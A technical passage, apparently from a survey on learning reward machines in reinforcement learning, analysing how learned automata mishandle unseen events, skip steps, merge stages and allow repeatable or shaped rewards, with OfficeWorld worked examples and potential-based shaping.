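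In Xu and colleagues' full algorithm, the environment supplies the agent's actual rewards, but the sink's constant reward of 1 still enters through the counterfactual updates. Every step the agent takes before it reaches the sink also updates the estimates for the sink with this reward, so they climb towards 10 before the agent has ever been there. In the previous section's example of mail after coffee, this sink raises the false target from 1 towards 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10.

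The agent's first trip to the mail with coffee contradicts the machine, but in the OfficeWorld experiments the algorithm infers a new machine only once every 30 episodes, each of which can last 1,000 steps. When it does, the new traces define the transition for mail in that state. Any other transition left undefined after the merges still leads to the sink.

Gaps can also arise after the goal. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) compares learned machines with the true one on a task that gives a reward of 10 for reaching the goal. After the goal, the true machine moves to a new state that always outputs 0. In two of the learned machines, the transition that outputs 10 leads back to the state it came from. Every episode ends at the goal, so no trace can show the difference and no agent can exploit it. If the episodes continued and the agent could repeat the goal event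 at every step, it would earn a discounted return of 100 at a discount factor of 0.9.

### Leaving the entry undefined

A learner can also leave unseen transitions out of the automaton. In the probabilistic automata that FlexFringe learns, a missing transition has probability 0, so any new sequence that needs it also gets probability 0. This helps find anomalies in logs, because unfamiliar sequences stand out.

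State merging normally hides some of these gaps. When two states merge and only one has a transition for some label, the merged state keeps that transition, even though no trace showed it for the other state. Verwer and Hammerschmidt include an option that forbids a merge if it would add a new transition to a state the algorithm has already settled on. This option leaves more gaps visible, but it also allows fewer merges, so the automaton is usually larger.

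A reinforcement learning agent needs a reward at every step, so a designer who leaves entries undefined must decide what happens when the agent reaches one. The program could end the episode, or it could withhold the reward and ask a person what the event means. Asking is the only option here that can treat the decoration and the mail differently. It is also practical in the Coffee task, where 14 undefined entries mean at most 14 questions, but noisy sensors could raise that limit to 508. If the program asks only when the label arrives, the agent will already have broken the decoration.

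### Learners that fill every entry themselves

Some learners have no separate convention for unseen events because their search fills in every entry of the transition table. In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) infer a reward machine from how an optimal agent acts, without seeing its rewards. One of the two main challenges they name is that a given environment may never exercise some of the machine's transitions. Their method uses a SAT solver with a "full specification" constraint, which requires a next state for every label in every state. If no example restricts an entry, any next state satisfies the formula, so the entry depends on which solution the solver finds first.

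Enough data can remove this freedom. In one of the paper's tasks, an agent patrols four rooms in a fixed order. Given the agent's policy for label sequences of up to six steps, the solver finds exactly six solutions, all of them the true machine with its states renamed. In a version with an added hallway whose label never changes the machine's state, the method again recovers the machine, this time from sequences of up to nine steps. Reaching every state now takes longer sequences because the agent has to pass through the hallway between rooms.

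In another task, a robot must stack blocks without passing through a forbidden configuration. More than 1,000 machines with up to four states fit the data. The robot acts at random both after it succeeds and after it breaks the rule, so its policy doesn't distinguish the two situations. More observations of the same policy would not help.

Shehab and colleagues also offer an optional constraint for tasks where it doesn't matter how long an event lasts. If a label leads into a state, repeating that label must keep the automaton in that state. This settles one of the 14 open entries in the Coffee automaton, because {coffee} leads into u₁ and a second {coffee} must therefore stay there.

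An automaton trained by gradient descent has a value in every entry of its transition table before training begins. *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (Dewidar and Umili, 2025) trains this table together with a neural network that turns raw observations into symbols. For each symbol and state, the table has a row of probabilities over next states, computed as softmax(θ/τ), where θ are trainable parameters and τ is 0.5 in the experiments. Softmax exponentiates each value and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. Training adjusts the parameters until the machine's predicted rewards match the observed ones.

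The training signal for a row is proportional to the probability that the model gives to that row's symbol and state. If the training episodes never involve the pair, the row's parameters stay close to their initial values. The paper does not specify those values or a rule for such rows. With five states and equal parameters, each next state has a probability of 0.2. If one parameter starts 1 higher than the other four, its state has a probability of e² / (e² + 4), about 65%. An untrained row can therefore give a fairly confident transition to a state selected by chance.

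An unseen event may not reach an untouched row, because the network has to spread every observation over a fixed set of symbols, five in the experiments. If mail was absent from its training data, the network still assigns it to one or more of those five, and the machine follows their transitions. If the network misclassifies mail as the office, the machine would count a delivery. The agent would not earn a false reward, because Dewidar and Umili use the machine as memory and take the reward from the environment, but its record of the task's progress would be wrong.

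Half of the paper's test tasks include items the agent must always avoid. The agent gets an immediate negative reward for violations during training, so the relevant rows do get data. The method's lead over recurrent neural networks is clearest on these tasks, which the paper attributes to the strong and frequent feedback.

### Why staying put is the usual default, and when it fails

Most events are irrelevant to most tasks. *Hierarchies of Reward Machines* (2022) describes a reward machine as a compact representation of traces that uses key events and ignores everything else. OfficeWorld's three standard tasks, Coffee, CoffeeMail (take both coffee and mail to the office) and VisitABCD (visit A, B, C and D in order), share the same eight events. For each task, the table counts the attainable entries that should leave the state unchanged in the smallest correct automaton.

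| Task | Attainable entries | Entries that should leave the state unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 18 | 14 (78%) |
| CoffeeMail | 36 | 27 (75%) |
| VisitABCD | 36 | 28 (78%) |

These figures are high partly because at most one event happens at a time. Of all 512 entries in the Coffee automaton, only 128 (25%) should leave the state unchanged, because most of the 256 labels contain coffee, office or decoration. In an environment where many events are often true at once, guessing that the state stays the same is wrong more often, and more depends on how well the learned formulas generalise.

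Assuming that a missing transition leaves the state unchanged is also a poor guess when the task regulates every step, as in Xu and colleagues' driving task, which requires a stop of exactly one time unit. The true machine has one state for driving on an ordinary road and another for having stopped there. A driving car either stops and enters the second state or breaks the rule. A stopped car either moves on or breaks the rule. Every label changes the state in both cases, so the assumption would be wrong for any transition missing from either state.

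When a task has prohibitions, staying put becomes a worse default as more traces are recorded. After the single successful walk in the Coffee task, staying put is right on 12 of the 14 open entries. If the designer then adds enough successful deliveries to cover every harmless cell both with and without coffee, the traces fill in those 12 entries. The two that remain open are {decoration} in u₀ and {decoration} in u₁, because a successful delivery never crosses a decoration. The automaton should reject in both cases, so staying put is now wrong on every open entry.

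## Rewarding skipped steps and wrong orders

A learned automaton can also mishandle events that appear in every successful trace. A learner that prefers small automata includes a step only if no smaller automaton fits the traces, and when there are only a few successful episodes, an automaton that lacks the step often fits them.

### How the coffee step disappears

Suppose the record contains the goal trace ⟨{coffee}, {office}⟩ and the incomplete trace ⟨{coffee}⟩. The smallest automaton that fits both has two states, u₀ and u_A. It must stay in u₀ when it reads {coffee}, because moving to u_A would accept the incomplete trace. To accept the goal trace, it must then move from u₀ to u_A when it reads {office}. The table shows how this automaton and the intended one process both traces and a third trace that isn't in the record.

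| Trace | In the record as | States in the smallest automaton | States in the intended automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨{coffee}, {office}⟩ | Goal | u₀, u₀, u_A | u₀, u₁, u_A |
| ⟨{coffee}⟩ | Incomplete | u₀, u₀ | u₀, u₁ |
| ⟨{office}⟩ | Absent | u₀, u_A | u₀, u₀ |

Both automata fit the record, and the smaller one is the office-alone automaton, which makes the shortcut worth more than a proper delivery.

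If the record also contains ⟨{office}⟩ as an incomplete trace, {coffee} and {office} must both leave u₀ unchanged in a two-state automaton. But then the goal trace ⟨{coffee}, {office}⟩ also ends in u₀. The learner therefore needs a third state, and {coffee} has to lead to it.

The missing trace can't occur in some environments, such as the grid in which the coffee machine blocks the way to the office. Parac and colleagues list this as a limitation of Prob-IRM and of minimal learners in general, and they note that sensor noise may accidentally help. A false office detection before the coffee would help, because it would show that the office event alone doesn't complete the task, but a missed coffee detection would suggest that it does, because the successful episode would be recorded as the goal trace ⟨{office}⟩.

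Furelos-Blanco and colleagues reduce the problem by learning one automaton from many grids. Their OfficeWorld experiments use sets of 50 randomly generated grids, so the agent can probably reach the office without coffee in at least some of them. However, the designer needs many versions of the environment, which are much easier to create in a simulator than in a real building.

### Visiting A, B, C and D in order

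In the VisitABCD task, A stands for the label {A}, and likewise for B, C and D. The intended automaton does not advance on visits that come out of turn, so it rewards any trace that contains A, B, C and D in that order, whatever comes in between. An agent can visit each location once in 24 different orders, and 23 of them are wrong.

Suppose the record contains the goal trace ⟨A, B, C, D⟩ and its prefixes ⟨A⟩, ⟨A, B⟩ and ⟨A, B, C⟩ as incomplete traces. The smallest automaton that fits these traces goes from u₀ to u_A on D and ignores everything else, so it rewards all 23 wrong orders of the four events.

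The number of extra traces needed depends on which automata the learner considers. In the simplest case, it considers only chains, which are automata that wait for one named event, then another, and ignore all other events. Every chain that fits the record ends with D but may leave out A, B or C.

| Incomplete traces added | Smallest chain that fits | Wrong orders it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| None | D | 23 |
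| ⟨A, B, D⟩ | C, D | 11 |
| ⟨A, B, D⟩ and ⟨A, C, D⟩ | B, C, D | 3 |
| ⟨A, B, D⟩, ⟨A, C, D⟩ and ⟨B, C, D⟩ | A, B, C, D | 0 |

The three wrong orders in the third row are B, A, C, D; B, C, A, D; and B, C, D, A. The agent can visit A at any point, or never.

Each of the three added traces skips exactly one location. A single incomplete trace, ⟨B, A, C, B, D⟩, can replace them. It contains ⟨A, B, D⟩, ⟨A, C, D⟩ and ⟨B, C, D⟩ as subsequences but not ⟨A, B, C, D⟩, so it rules out every chain that is too short.

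A learner that can send any event to any state has more ways to get by with fewer states, so it needs more evidence. Six incomplete traces are enough to make it use four separate stages before u_A: ⟨D⟩, ⟨A, D⟩, ⟨C, D⟩, ⟨A, B, D⟩, ⟨A, C, D⟩ and ⟨B, C, D⟩. Each trace separates one of the six pairs of stages. For example, C followed by D completes the task after A and B but, as ⟨C, D⟩ shows, not from the start, so the automaton must be in different states at those two points. If any of the six traces is missing, an automaton with one fewer state fits the rest. The Coffee task has two stages, so it has only one pair, which ⟨{office}⟩ separates.

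These six traces determine the number of stages but don't exclude any wrong order. For example, an automaton that accepts after any four events also has four stages before u_A. It accepts the goal trace and rejects the six incomplete traces, which have at most three events each, but it also rewards all 23 wrong orders. Only traces with at least four events can rule it out.

In practice, learners use many more traces than these minimums. In Furelos-Blanco and colleagues' experiments with one of their hierarchical methods, learning the final Coffee automaton took an average of 3.2 incomplete traces. The final VisitABCD automaton took an average of 38.1, along with 15.2 dead-end traces and 1.6 goal traces. The average time spent learning automata was 0.4 seconds for Coffee and 163.2 seconds for VisitABCD. The traces came from whatever the agent happened to do when the current automaton was wrong,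 and nobody selected them for what they would rule out.

### Transition conditions that are too loose

The automaton that accepts any four events has the right number of states, but its edges apply to too many labels. ISA represents each edge with a fact that the edge exists and rules that block it at certain steps. An edge without rules applies to every label, which makes ISA prone to this error. A rule that blocks the edge whenever office is false gives it the condition "office", and adding a rule that blocks it whenever decoration is true changes the condition to "office and not decoration".

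Because ISA prefers the smallest set of rules, every condition starts empty, and ISA adds a term only when some trace requires one. ISA can learn the earlier example of two edges without conditions from the goal trace ⟨{coffee}, {office}⟩ and the incomplete traces ⟨{coffee}⟩ and ⟨{office}⟩. The next table starts from this example and adds more incomplete traces.

| Incomplete trace added | Condition from u₀ to u₁ | Condition from u₁ to u_A | Example of a wrong trace that earns the reward |
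|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | ⟨{mail}, {A}⟩ |
| ⟨{mail}, {office}⟩ | coffee | None | ⟨{coffee}, {mail}⟩ |
| ⟨{coffee}, {mail}⟩ as well | coffee | office | None, if decorations end the episode |

After the first addition, the agent has to fetch coffee but can then take it to any location with an event. Each edge needs its own trace to show that an unrelated event isn't enough.

One such trace per edge is enough here only because Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, in their OfficeWorld experiments, forbid conditions that consist entirely of negated events. Without that rule, "not mail" would be just as short as "coffee" and fit the second row equally well. The agent could then earn the reward with ⟨{A}, {office}⟩. The restriction suits these tasks, but it would exclude the correct automaton for a task with a step such as "wait until the alarm is off".

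ISA can also learn the wrong condition when two events occur in the same cell. If the coffee machine is in the same cell as A, the agent observes {coffee, A}, and the condition "A" explains the trace as well as "coffee" does. Adding a second grid with the coffee machine elsewhere distinguishes the two conditions. Alternatively, the designer can give the learner only the relevant events, an option that Furelos-Blanco and colleagues also describe. This makes learning much faster, but the designer has to know which events matter, which is part of what the learner was supposed to learn.

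### Examples made from prefixes

Prob-IRM's prefix examples are an easy way to prevent some of these errors because they rule out automata that accept too early. For example, an automaton that accepts any two labels reaches u_A at the coffee on the goal trace ⟨{mail}, {coffee}, {office}⟩, so the prefix ⟨{mail}, {coffee}⟩ rules it out.

Prefixes don't always correct an automaton that skips a step. The only proper prefix of ⟨{coffee}, {office}⟩ is ⟨{coffee}⟩, which the office-alone automaton already handles correctly. But if the agent visits the office, leaves to fetch coffee and then returns, the goal trace is ⟨{office}, {coffee}, {office}⟩. Its first prefix is ⟨{office}⟩, the trace that the record lacked. Prefixes are therefore most useful when they come from successful episodes with detours, which are common early in training. An expert demonstrator who goes straight to the coffee machine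 and then to the office provides no prefix that reaches the office without coffee.

A trace of n labels adds at most n − 1 prefix examples, and ILASP's search becomes harder as examples accumulate. Noise can also make examples conflict. Prob-IRM samples possible label sequences from uncertain sensor readings, and a sample from a successful episode may omit the office. The learner then has ⟨{coffee}⟩ both as a goal example from this sample and as an incomplete example from the prefix of another, and must use the two examples' penalties to choose between them. Parac and colleagues' ablation experiments, which change or remove parts of the system one at a time, don't test the prefix examples separately, so the effect of these examples on wrong rewards is unknown.

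The system also generates examples from its current reward machine. It takes each path to u_A or u_R, forms every subsequence of the conditions along the path, and classifies each resulting trace by the state the machine ends in. If the machine for VisitABCD is correct, this produces ⟨A, B, D⟩, ⟨A, C, D⟩ and ⟨B, C, D⟩ as incomplete examples, so the record keeps evidence against skipped steps even after the agent stops skipping them. But if the current machine is the office-alone automaton, the procedure produces ⟨{office}⟩ as a goal example and reinforces the error. Parac and colleagues limit this risk by giving generated examples a quarter of the weight of examples from episodes. In a test where the agent had to touch four coloured balls in order, using sensors that were 80% accurate, the generated examples made learning converge substantially faster.

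### DeepSynth's limits on new sequences

*Symbolic Task Inference in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hasanbeig, Jeppu and colleagues, 2024) describes DeepSynth, which learns only from positive traces, meaning any label sequences the environment has produced, whether or not the task succeeded. A one-state automaton that allows every label at every step fits any set of such traces, so preferring automata with few states would be useless by itself.

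DeepSynth therefore has a setting, l, that limits how far the automaton can generalise. A SAT solver finds the smallest automaton that fits the traces, and DeepSynth then lists every label sequence of length l that the automaton allows but that never appears in the traces. It forbids these sequences and searches again until none remain. A larger l keeps the automaton closer to the traces.

With l = 2 and the single trace ⟨{coffee}, {office}⟩, the one-state automaton fails the check because it allows {office} followed by {coffee}, among other unseen pairs. The smallest automaton that passes has three states and allows only coffee followed by office. No incomplete trace is needed to keep the coffee step, even if the office is unreachable without coffee. Parac and colleagues suggest a similar check for Prob-IRM but warn that the right value of l depends on the task.

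The check examines only l consecutive labels at a time. Suppose the traces are ⟨{coffee}, {mail}, {office}⟩ and ⟨{A}, {mail}, {B}⟩. With l = 2, the smallest automaton uses one state for "after coffee" and "after A", because mail follows both. It therefore allows ⟨{A}, {mail}, {office}⟩, in which every adjacent pair of labels appears in the traces but the coffee is missing. With l = 3, the program would forbid this sequence. In general, l must be large enough to span the skipped step, the later step that depends on it, and everything between them.

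Hasanbeig and colleagues note that a longer l gives the SAT solver a harder problem. Nine labels can form 81 sequences of length 2, 729 of length 3 and 6,561 of length 4. The check also forbids harmless variations that nobody has recorded yet, such as passing A on the way from the coffee machine to the office.

A second setting, w, mainly affects speed. DeepSynth first fits the automaton to overlapping segments of w labels instead of whole traces. It then checks whether the automaton accepts each full trace. If the automaton rejects one, DeepSynth adds the shortest rejected prefix as a constraint. The final automaton is guaranteed to accept every recorded trace, whatever the values of the two settings.

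Hasanbeig and colleagues use the default values, w = 3 and l = 2, and don't compare them with other values. With these defaults, the learned automaton had more states than the true task automaton in 6 of 23 benchmarks and the same number in the other 17. They attribute the extra states to the agent not knowing which of the labels it observed before the reward were necessary. The extra paths did little harm because DeepSynth uses the automaton to guide exploration, while the environment supplies the task's reward. The results therefore don't show how often such an automaton would reward the wrong sequence if it were the agent's only source of reward.

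### Separate memories for rewards and transitions

As in the cookie task, a minimal reward machine can omit something the agent needs to remember. In an example from Wu and colleagues, an agent has to fetch a key, use it to enter a locked room with a toilet, and then sit on a sofa in another room. The agent sees only which room it is in. The smallest correct reward machine has two states, before and after the toilet. It leaves out the key because no episode reaches the toilet without it, just as a learner leaves out the coffee when the coffee machine blocks the way to the office. The rewards are right, but the agent can't tell from the machine's state whether it can open the door.

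Wu and colleagues therefore learn a second automaton, a transition machine, which predicts the agent's next observation. For rewards and transitions separately, they look for the machine with the fewest states that still predicts correctly. The transition machine then keeps track of the key, so the reward machine can stay small. This fixes the agent's memory, but the two-state reward machine is still over-generalised if the designer wants to require the key even in a house where the door is unlocked.

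The search uses state merging, which combines each new state with the first state that the traces allow. With too few traces, the machine it returns can depend on the order of the merges. Wu and colleagues prove that the result is correct and minimal if the traces visit every state, use every transition and contain conflicting outputs for any two histories that lead to different states. For VisitABCD, the traces would need to cover at least the 16 combinations of four stages and four locations. The method often succeeds even when the traces don't meet these conditions.

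### The case for the smallest automaton

Preferring small automata has advantages. Xu and colleagues' convergence proof relies on this preference, because a search for the smallest automaton never has to go beyond the size of the true one, so it has only finitely many candidates to eliminate. Small automata also leave out coincidences. If the agent passed the mail on its only successful delivery, a four-state automaton that requires coffee, mail and office in that order fits the trace, but it would give no reward for any delivery that doesn't pass the mail.

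Experiments show that automata can become very large without effective pressure to keep them small. Hasanbeig and colleagues ran a state-merging tool on a crafting task for which DeepSynth found a six-state automaton. The tool's smallest automaton that fitted the traces well had 49 states, while other configurations overgeneralised, in extreme cases to a single state. Wu and colleagues tested their method on a 25-by-25 grid where the reward machine needed only two states. When they withheld the transition machine's state from the reward learner, it returned 15 states from 10,000 traces and 218 from 1,000. The learner was using extra reward states to account for hidden changes in the environment, and it added far more of them when it had less data.

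Removing a step from a chain always causes over-generalisation, because correct sequences are still rewarded but some incomplete ones are too. Adding an unnecessary step makes the automaton generalise too little, so some correct sequences go unrewarded. If the learned automaton is the only source of reward, a missing step is usually more dangerous, because it can give the agent a shortcut.

Parac and colleagues tested this balance on the CoffeeMail task by varying the total penalty for examples that the machine fails to explain. With low totals of 100 and 200, the learner favoured compact machines so strongly that agents couldn't solve the task reliably. Higher totals improved performance but made it more variable. If the labels are noisy, a machine that explains every trace would also reproduce sensor errors. To learn that coffee matters and mail doesn't, the learner needs traces in which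 the agent skips one or the other, and a stronger preference for larger machines can't replace them.

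## Stages merged into one, and rewards that can be collected again and again

A search for the smallest automaton can drop a step when no trace shows that the step matters. State merging can do the same, and it can also join the end of a task to its beginning. The agent can then collect the reward repeatedly by finishing the task and starting again.

### How RPNI-RM merges states

Most state-merging methods descend from RPNI (regular positive and negative inference), a 1992 algorithm for automata that accept or reject sequences. *Passive Model Learning of Visibly Deterministic Context-free Grammars* (2025) notes that later work extended it to Mealy machines. RPNI-RM, the version that Xu and colleagues use, works as follows:

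1. Build a tree with one state for every prefix of every trace. If a trace continues from a prefix with label ℓ and reward r, a transition ℓ/r leads to the state for the longer prefix.
2. Choose two states and merge them into one that has the transitions of both.
3. Restore determinism. If the merged state has two transitions with the same label, merge the states they lead to, and repeat this as often as necessary.
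4. Check the machine against the traces. If two transitions with the same label but different rewards have collided, undo the whole attempt, including the extra merges from step 3. Otherwise keep the result.
5. Stop when no two states can merge, and send any missing transitions to a sink.

The result can depend on the order in which the algorithm tries the pairs. In the pseudocode of *Scalable Learning of One-Counter Automata via State-Merging Algorithms* (2025), RPNI sorts the prefixes by length and then alphabetically. *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning* (2025) describes a common way to limit the number of pairs. Red states are those the algorithm already treats as distinct from each other, and blue states are one transition away from a red state. The algorithm tries to merge each blue state with a red one, and turns the blue state red if every attempt fails. *Example-Free Learning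 of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) notes that RPNI still doesn't fully specify the order. The examples below take blue states by length and then alphabetically, and try the oldest red state first, which is always the start of the task.

### A delivery that should pay once

In this example, a stands for picking up coffee and b for reaching the office. The designer wants to give a reward of 1 for the first b that comes after an a, and nothing from then on. Unlike in the standard Coffee task, the episode continues after the delivery. The traces omit steps without an event. The intended machine has three states: before the coffee, carrying the coffee, and done.

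Suppose the record contains only the trace a/0, b/1. The tree has a start state q₀, a state q₁ after a, and a state q₂ after b. The algorithm first tries to merge q₁ with q₀. The only transition out of q₀ is labelled a and the only one out of q₁ is labelled b, so there is no conflict and the algorithm keeps the merge. It then merges q₂, which has no outgoing transitions, with q₀ too. The learned machine has a single state and gives a reward of 1 for every b, whether or not the agent has coffee.

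Suppose the examples also include the trace b/0, a visit to the office without coffee. Merging q₁ with q₀ would give one state both b/1 and b/0, so the algorithm undoes that merge and keeps the two states separate. But q₂ still has no outgoing transitions, so it merges with q₀ as before. The machine now requires coffee before the office, but it returns to the start after giving the reward, so each repetition of a and b earns the reward again.

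This merge succeeds because the trace ends at the reward. The last state of a trace has no outgoing transitions that could contradict a merge, and the algorithm compares it with the start state first. If every recorded episode ends when the agent gets its reward, RPNI-RM will therefore send the machine back to the start after the reward, unless determinism forces another merge first. Exact search doesn't solve the problem, because two states are enough to fit both traces and the intended machine has three.

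Evidence-driven state merging, a variant of RPNI, gives priority to merges that the data support. The data don't support merging q₂ with q₀, because q₂ has no outgoing transitions to compare. A learner that rejected every unsupported merge would keep q₂ separate, but its automaton would not specify what happens after the reward. Whether the agent could collect more would then depend on the completion convention.

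Only a trace with a second, unrewarded round can separate the "done" state q₂ from the start state q₀, because the two states give the same rewards for every sequence that doesn't contain an a followed at some point by a b. Suppose we add the trace a/0, b/1, a/0, b/0. Merging q₂ with q₀ would now force the algorithm to merge the state after the first a with the state after the second. The next b gives a reward of 1 in the first of these states and 0 in the second, so the algorithm undoes the merge.

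It then tries merging q₂ with q₁, which works because the only transition out of q₁ has the label b and the only one out of q₂ has the label a. In the resulting machine, b gives a reward every time and leaves the machine in the "carrying" state, while another a returns it to the start. The new trace replaces one reward cycle with a shorter one.

| Traces in the record | States, not counting the sink | What earns the reward |
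|---|---|---|
| a/0, b/1 | 1 | Every b |
| The above and b/0 | 2 | The b in every round of a and then b |
| The above and a/0, b/1, a/0, b/0 | 2 | Every b after an odd number of a's |
| The above, a/0, a/0, b/1 and a/0, b/1, a/0, b/0, a/0, b/0 | 3 | The first b after an a, once |

The two traces added in the last row are enough to produce the intended machine. In one, picking up coffee twice doesn't cancel the delivery. The other includes a third round, also without reward, which stops the algorithm from learning a machine that returns to its start state one event after the reward.

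### What the agent does with a repeatable reward

Suppose a round takes 10 steps, with the payment on the last one, and the discount factor is 0.99. The intended machine gives the delivery a value of 0.99⁹ ≈ 0.91. The machine that starts again after each payment promises

0.99⁹ + 0.99¹⁹ + 0.99²⁹ + … = 0.99⁹ / (1 − 0.99¹⁰) ≈ 9.55.

The agent keeps delivering coffee to the office until the episode ends. The first delivery earns the true reward, so the agent still gets a true return of 0.91. The extra rounds don't lower that return if the agent has nothing else to do and steps carry no penalty. With 1,000-step episodes, the undiscounted return would be 100 under the learned machine, while the true one would be 1.

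The error does harm because it makes the agent give up other rewards. Suppose a second errand also takes 10 steps, ends where it began, and gives a reward of 0.5 once, which both machines assign correctly. Under the learned machine, running the errand at the start of a round adds 0.5 × 0.99⁹ ≈ 0.46 to the return, but it delays all the later coffee rounds by 10 steps, which lowers the return by 9.55 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰) ≈ 0.91. The agent therefore never runs the errand, although running it after the first delivery would add 0.41 to the true return.

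The agent may also never end the episode. If it can do so by returning to a charger 10 steps away, the reward for returning must exceed 1 / (1 − 0.99¹⁰) ≈ 10.5 before the agent prefers it to more coffee rounds. Under the intended machine, any positive reward would be enough once the coffee is in the office.

The machine learned from the third row of the table is worse. An agent that can make b happen at every step, for instance by pushing against a wall in the office, can fetch coffee once and then stay there. Under this machine, its return is 0.99⁹ / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 91. Adding a correct trace to show that a second round earns nothing has therefore raised the return available under the learned machine from 9.55 to about 91.

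The first unpaid repetition contradicts the learned machine, but only if the environment supplies the true reward.

### Automata that can pay only a limited number of times

The machine that starts again after each reward is correct if the designer wants to reward every delivery. The traces a/0, b/1 and b/0 fit both that task and one that rewards only the first delivery, so the learner needs either another trace or a rule about the machine's structure to distinguish them.

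In ISA, the system of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, the accepting and rejecting states are absorbing, so a run that enters the accepting state u_A collects a reward of 1 and can't leave. No episode can earn more than 1, however badly the rest of the automaton generalises, but the automaton can still reward reaching the office without coffee.

Xu and colleagues describe a looser restriction for tasks with sparse rewards. The designer marks some states as final, and the machine outputs 1 when it enters a final state from a different state and 0 otherwise. A final state may not lie on any cycle except a self-loop, so the machine can enter each one only once, and a machine with n final states outputs 1 at most n times. Unlike ISA's rule, this allows one reward for getting the coffee and another for delivering it.

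RPNI-RM doesn't enforce this restriction, but a designer could add it to the check in step 4. Given the traces (a/0, b/1) and (b/0), the algorithm would then keep q₂ separate from the other two states, because merging it with q₀ would put a final state on a cycle and merging it with q₁ would create a self-loop that gives a reward. The learned machine would have the intended three states after two short traces. Its missing transitions would still lead to the sink, so the sink must output 0.

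Both rules exclude tasks in which the agent should keep receiving rewards indefinitely. Under ISA's rule, a security robot that should receive a reward for every patrol would receive one only for the first and have no incentive to start another. Under the looser rule, the designer would need a new final state for each rewarded patrol. The designer could instead restart the automaton after every patrol, but it would then have no record of earlier patrols and couldn't, for example, require the robot to alternate between two routes.

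Repeated events are not a problem in themselves. In one of the OfficeWorld tasks that Xu and colleagues use, the agent takes coffee to the office and then fetches coffee again for the front desk. A machine that gives a single reward at the end can express this task because it uses different states for the two trips.

For their OfficeWorld and CraftWorld experiments, Furelos-Blanco and colleagues go further and forbid all cycles between different states, mainly to shrink the search. This suits their tasks but excludes some other tasks that give a reward only once. If the agent can spill the coffee and has to fetch more, the automaton must be able to return from "has the coffee" to the start. An absorbing rejecting state has a similar drawback because it makes every failure permanent, even when the agent could fix it, for example by replacing a broken decoration.

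### Bonuses for progress

An automaton that gives its reward only once can still lead an agent to cycle endlessly if the designer adds rewards for getting closer to the goal. Designers often add such rewards, a practice called reward shaping, because a single reward at the end gives a learning agent little guidance.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. Their first experiments rewarded riding towards the goal but had no penalty for riding away, according to their account as quoted by Klassen (2016) in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

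Klassen reproduces the effect in a small example. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and a designer adds a bonus of 3 for every step in the right direction. A step forward then earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so each round trip gains 1. Without discounting, the agent can collect more than 100 this way and has no reason to finish.

A learned automaton can produce the same behaviour. Suppose that passing the mail sends the Coffee automaton from u₁ ("has the coffee") back to u₀, perhaps because of a bad merge, and that the designer gives a fixed bonus of 0.5 whenever the automaton enters u₁. The coffee machine is 5 steps from both the mail and the office. For an agent starting at the mail, with a discount factor of 0.99, one delivery is worth 0.5 × 0.99⁴ + 0.99⁹ ≈ 1.39. Going between the coffee machine and the mail forever is worth 0.5 × 0.99⁴ / (1 − 0.99¹⁰) ≈ 5.02.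 Any bonus above about 0.1 makes this loop worth more than delivering the coffee.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, trace some well-known failures of this sort to bonuses that don't come from a potential. A potential Φ assigns a number to each state, and the agent receives the discounted change in that number. For automaton states, the extra reward is

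F(u, u′) = γΦ(u′) − Φ(u).

Over n steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

Σ γᵗ[γΦ(uₜ₊₁) − Φ(uₜ)] = γⁿΦ(uₙ) − Φ(u₀), with t running from 0 to n − 1.

The sum telescopes because each step adds γᵗ⁺¹Φ(uₜ₊₁) and the next step subtracts it, leaving only the potential terms for the first and last states. If the automaton returns to u₀ after n steps, the total is −(1 − γⁿ)Φ(u₀). This is zero without discounting, and negative with discounting if Φ(u₀) is positive. If the agent never stops, the total approaches −Φ(u₀) whatever route it takes, so repeating a cycle earns no more than any other behaviour.

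Furelos-Blanco and colleagues compute their potential from the learned automaton as Φ(u) = |U| − d(u, u_A), where |U| is the number of states and d is the distance to the accepting state. If d is the length of the longest path without a cycle, one of their two distance measures, the Coffee automaton has Φ(u₀) = 2, Φ(u₁) = 3 and Φ(u_A) = 4. Picking up the coffee then earns 0.99 × 3 − 2 = 0.97, much like a fixed bonus, but if passing the mail sends the automaton back to u₀, that step earns 0.99 × 2 − 3 = −1.02. The rewards over the full 10-step round, including the small negative ones for staying in a state, total −0.19.

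This argument doesn't require the automaton to be correct. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) makes the general point that the optimal policies stay the same whether or not the potential is accurate. A poor potential can slow learning by misdirecting the agent, but it can't make a useless cycle worth repeating. It also can't remove a cycle from the underlying reward, so an agent whose machine rewards every round of a and b still prefers to repeat the round.

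Relearning the automaton also changes the potential. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) states the classical guarantee for fixed potentials, and *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* cites a 2012 extension to potentials that change over time. For the sum to telescope, each step must subtract the amount that the previous step added. ISA avoids a mismatch by ending any episode in which it relearns the automaton.

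### What has to happen when an episode ends

*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each transition normally removes the potential added by the one before it. When an episode ends, no later transition removes the last potential, so γⁿΦ(uₙ) stays in the agent's return. Terminal states therefore need a potential of zero.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two goals. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Ignoring the discount, the shaped returns are 1,000 and 110, so the agent goes to the goal with a reward of 0.

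ISA's potential doesn't meet this condition, because Φ(u_A) = |U|. This does no harm in a deterministic Coffee task with a correct automaton, because it adds 4γⁿ for finishing in n steps, which favours the shortest delivery as the task reward does.

With a wrong automaton, the leftover potential can matter. For example, the two-state automaton that accepts reaching the office without coffee has Φ(u₀) = 1 and Φ(u_A) = 2. Suppose the environment supplies the true reward, the automaton supplies only the shaping, and the episode ends when the automaton accepts. As in the earlier example, the discount factor is 0.9, the office is 3 steps away, and the proper route takes 10 steps.

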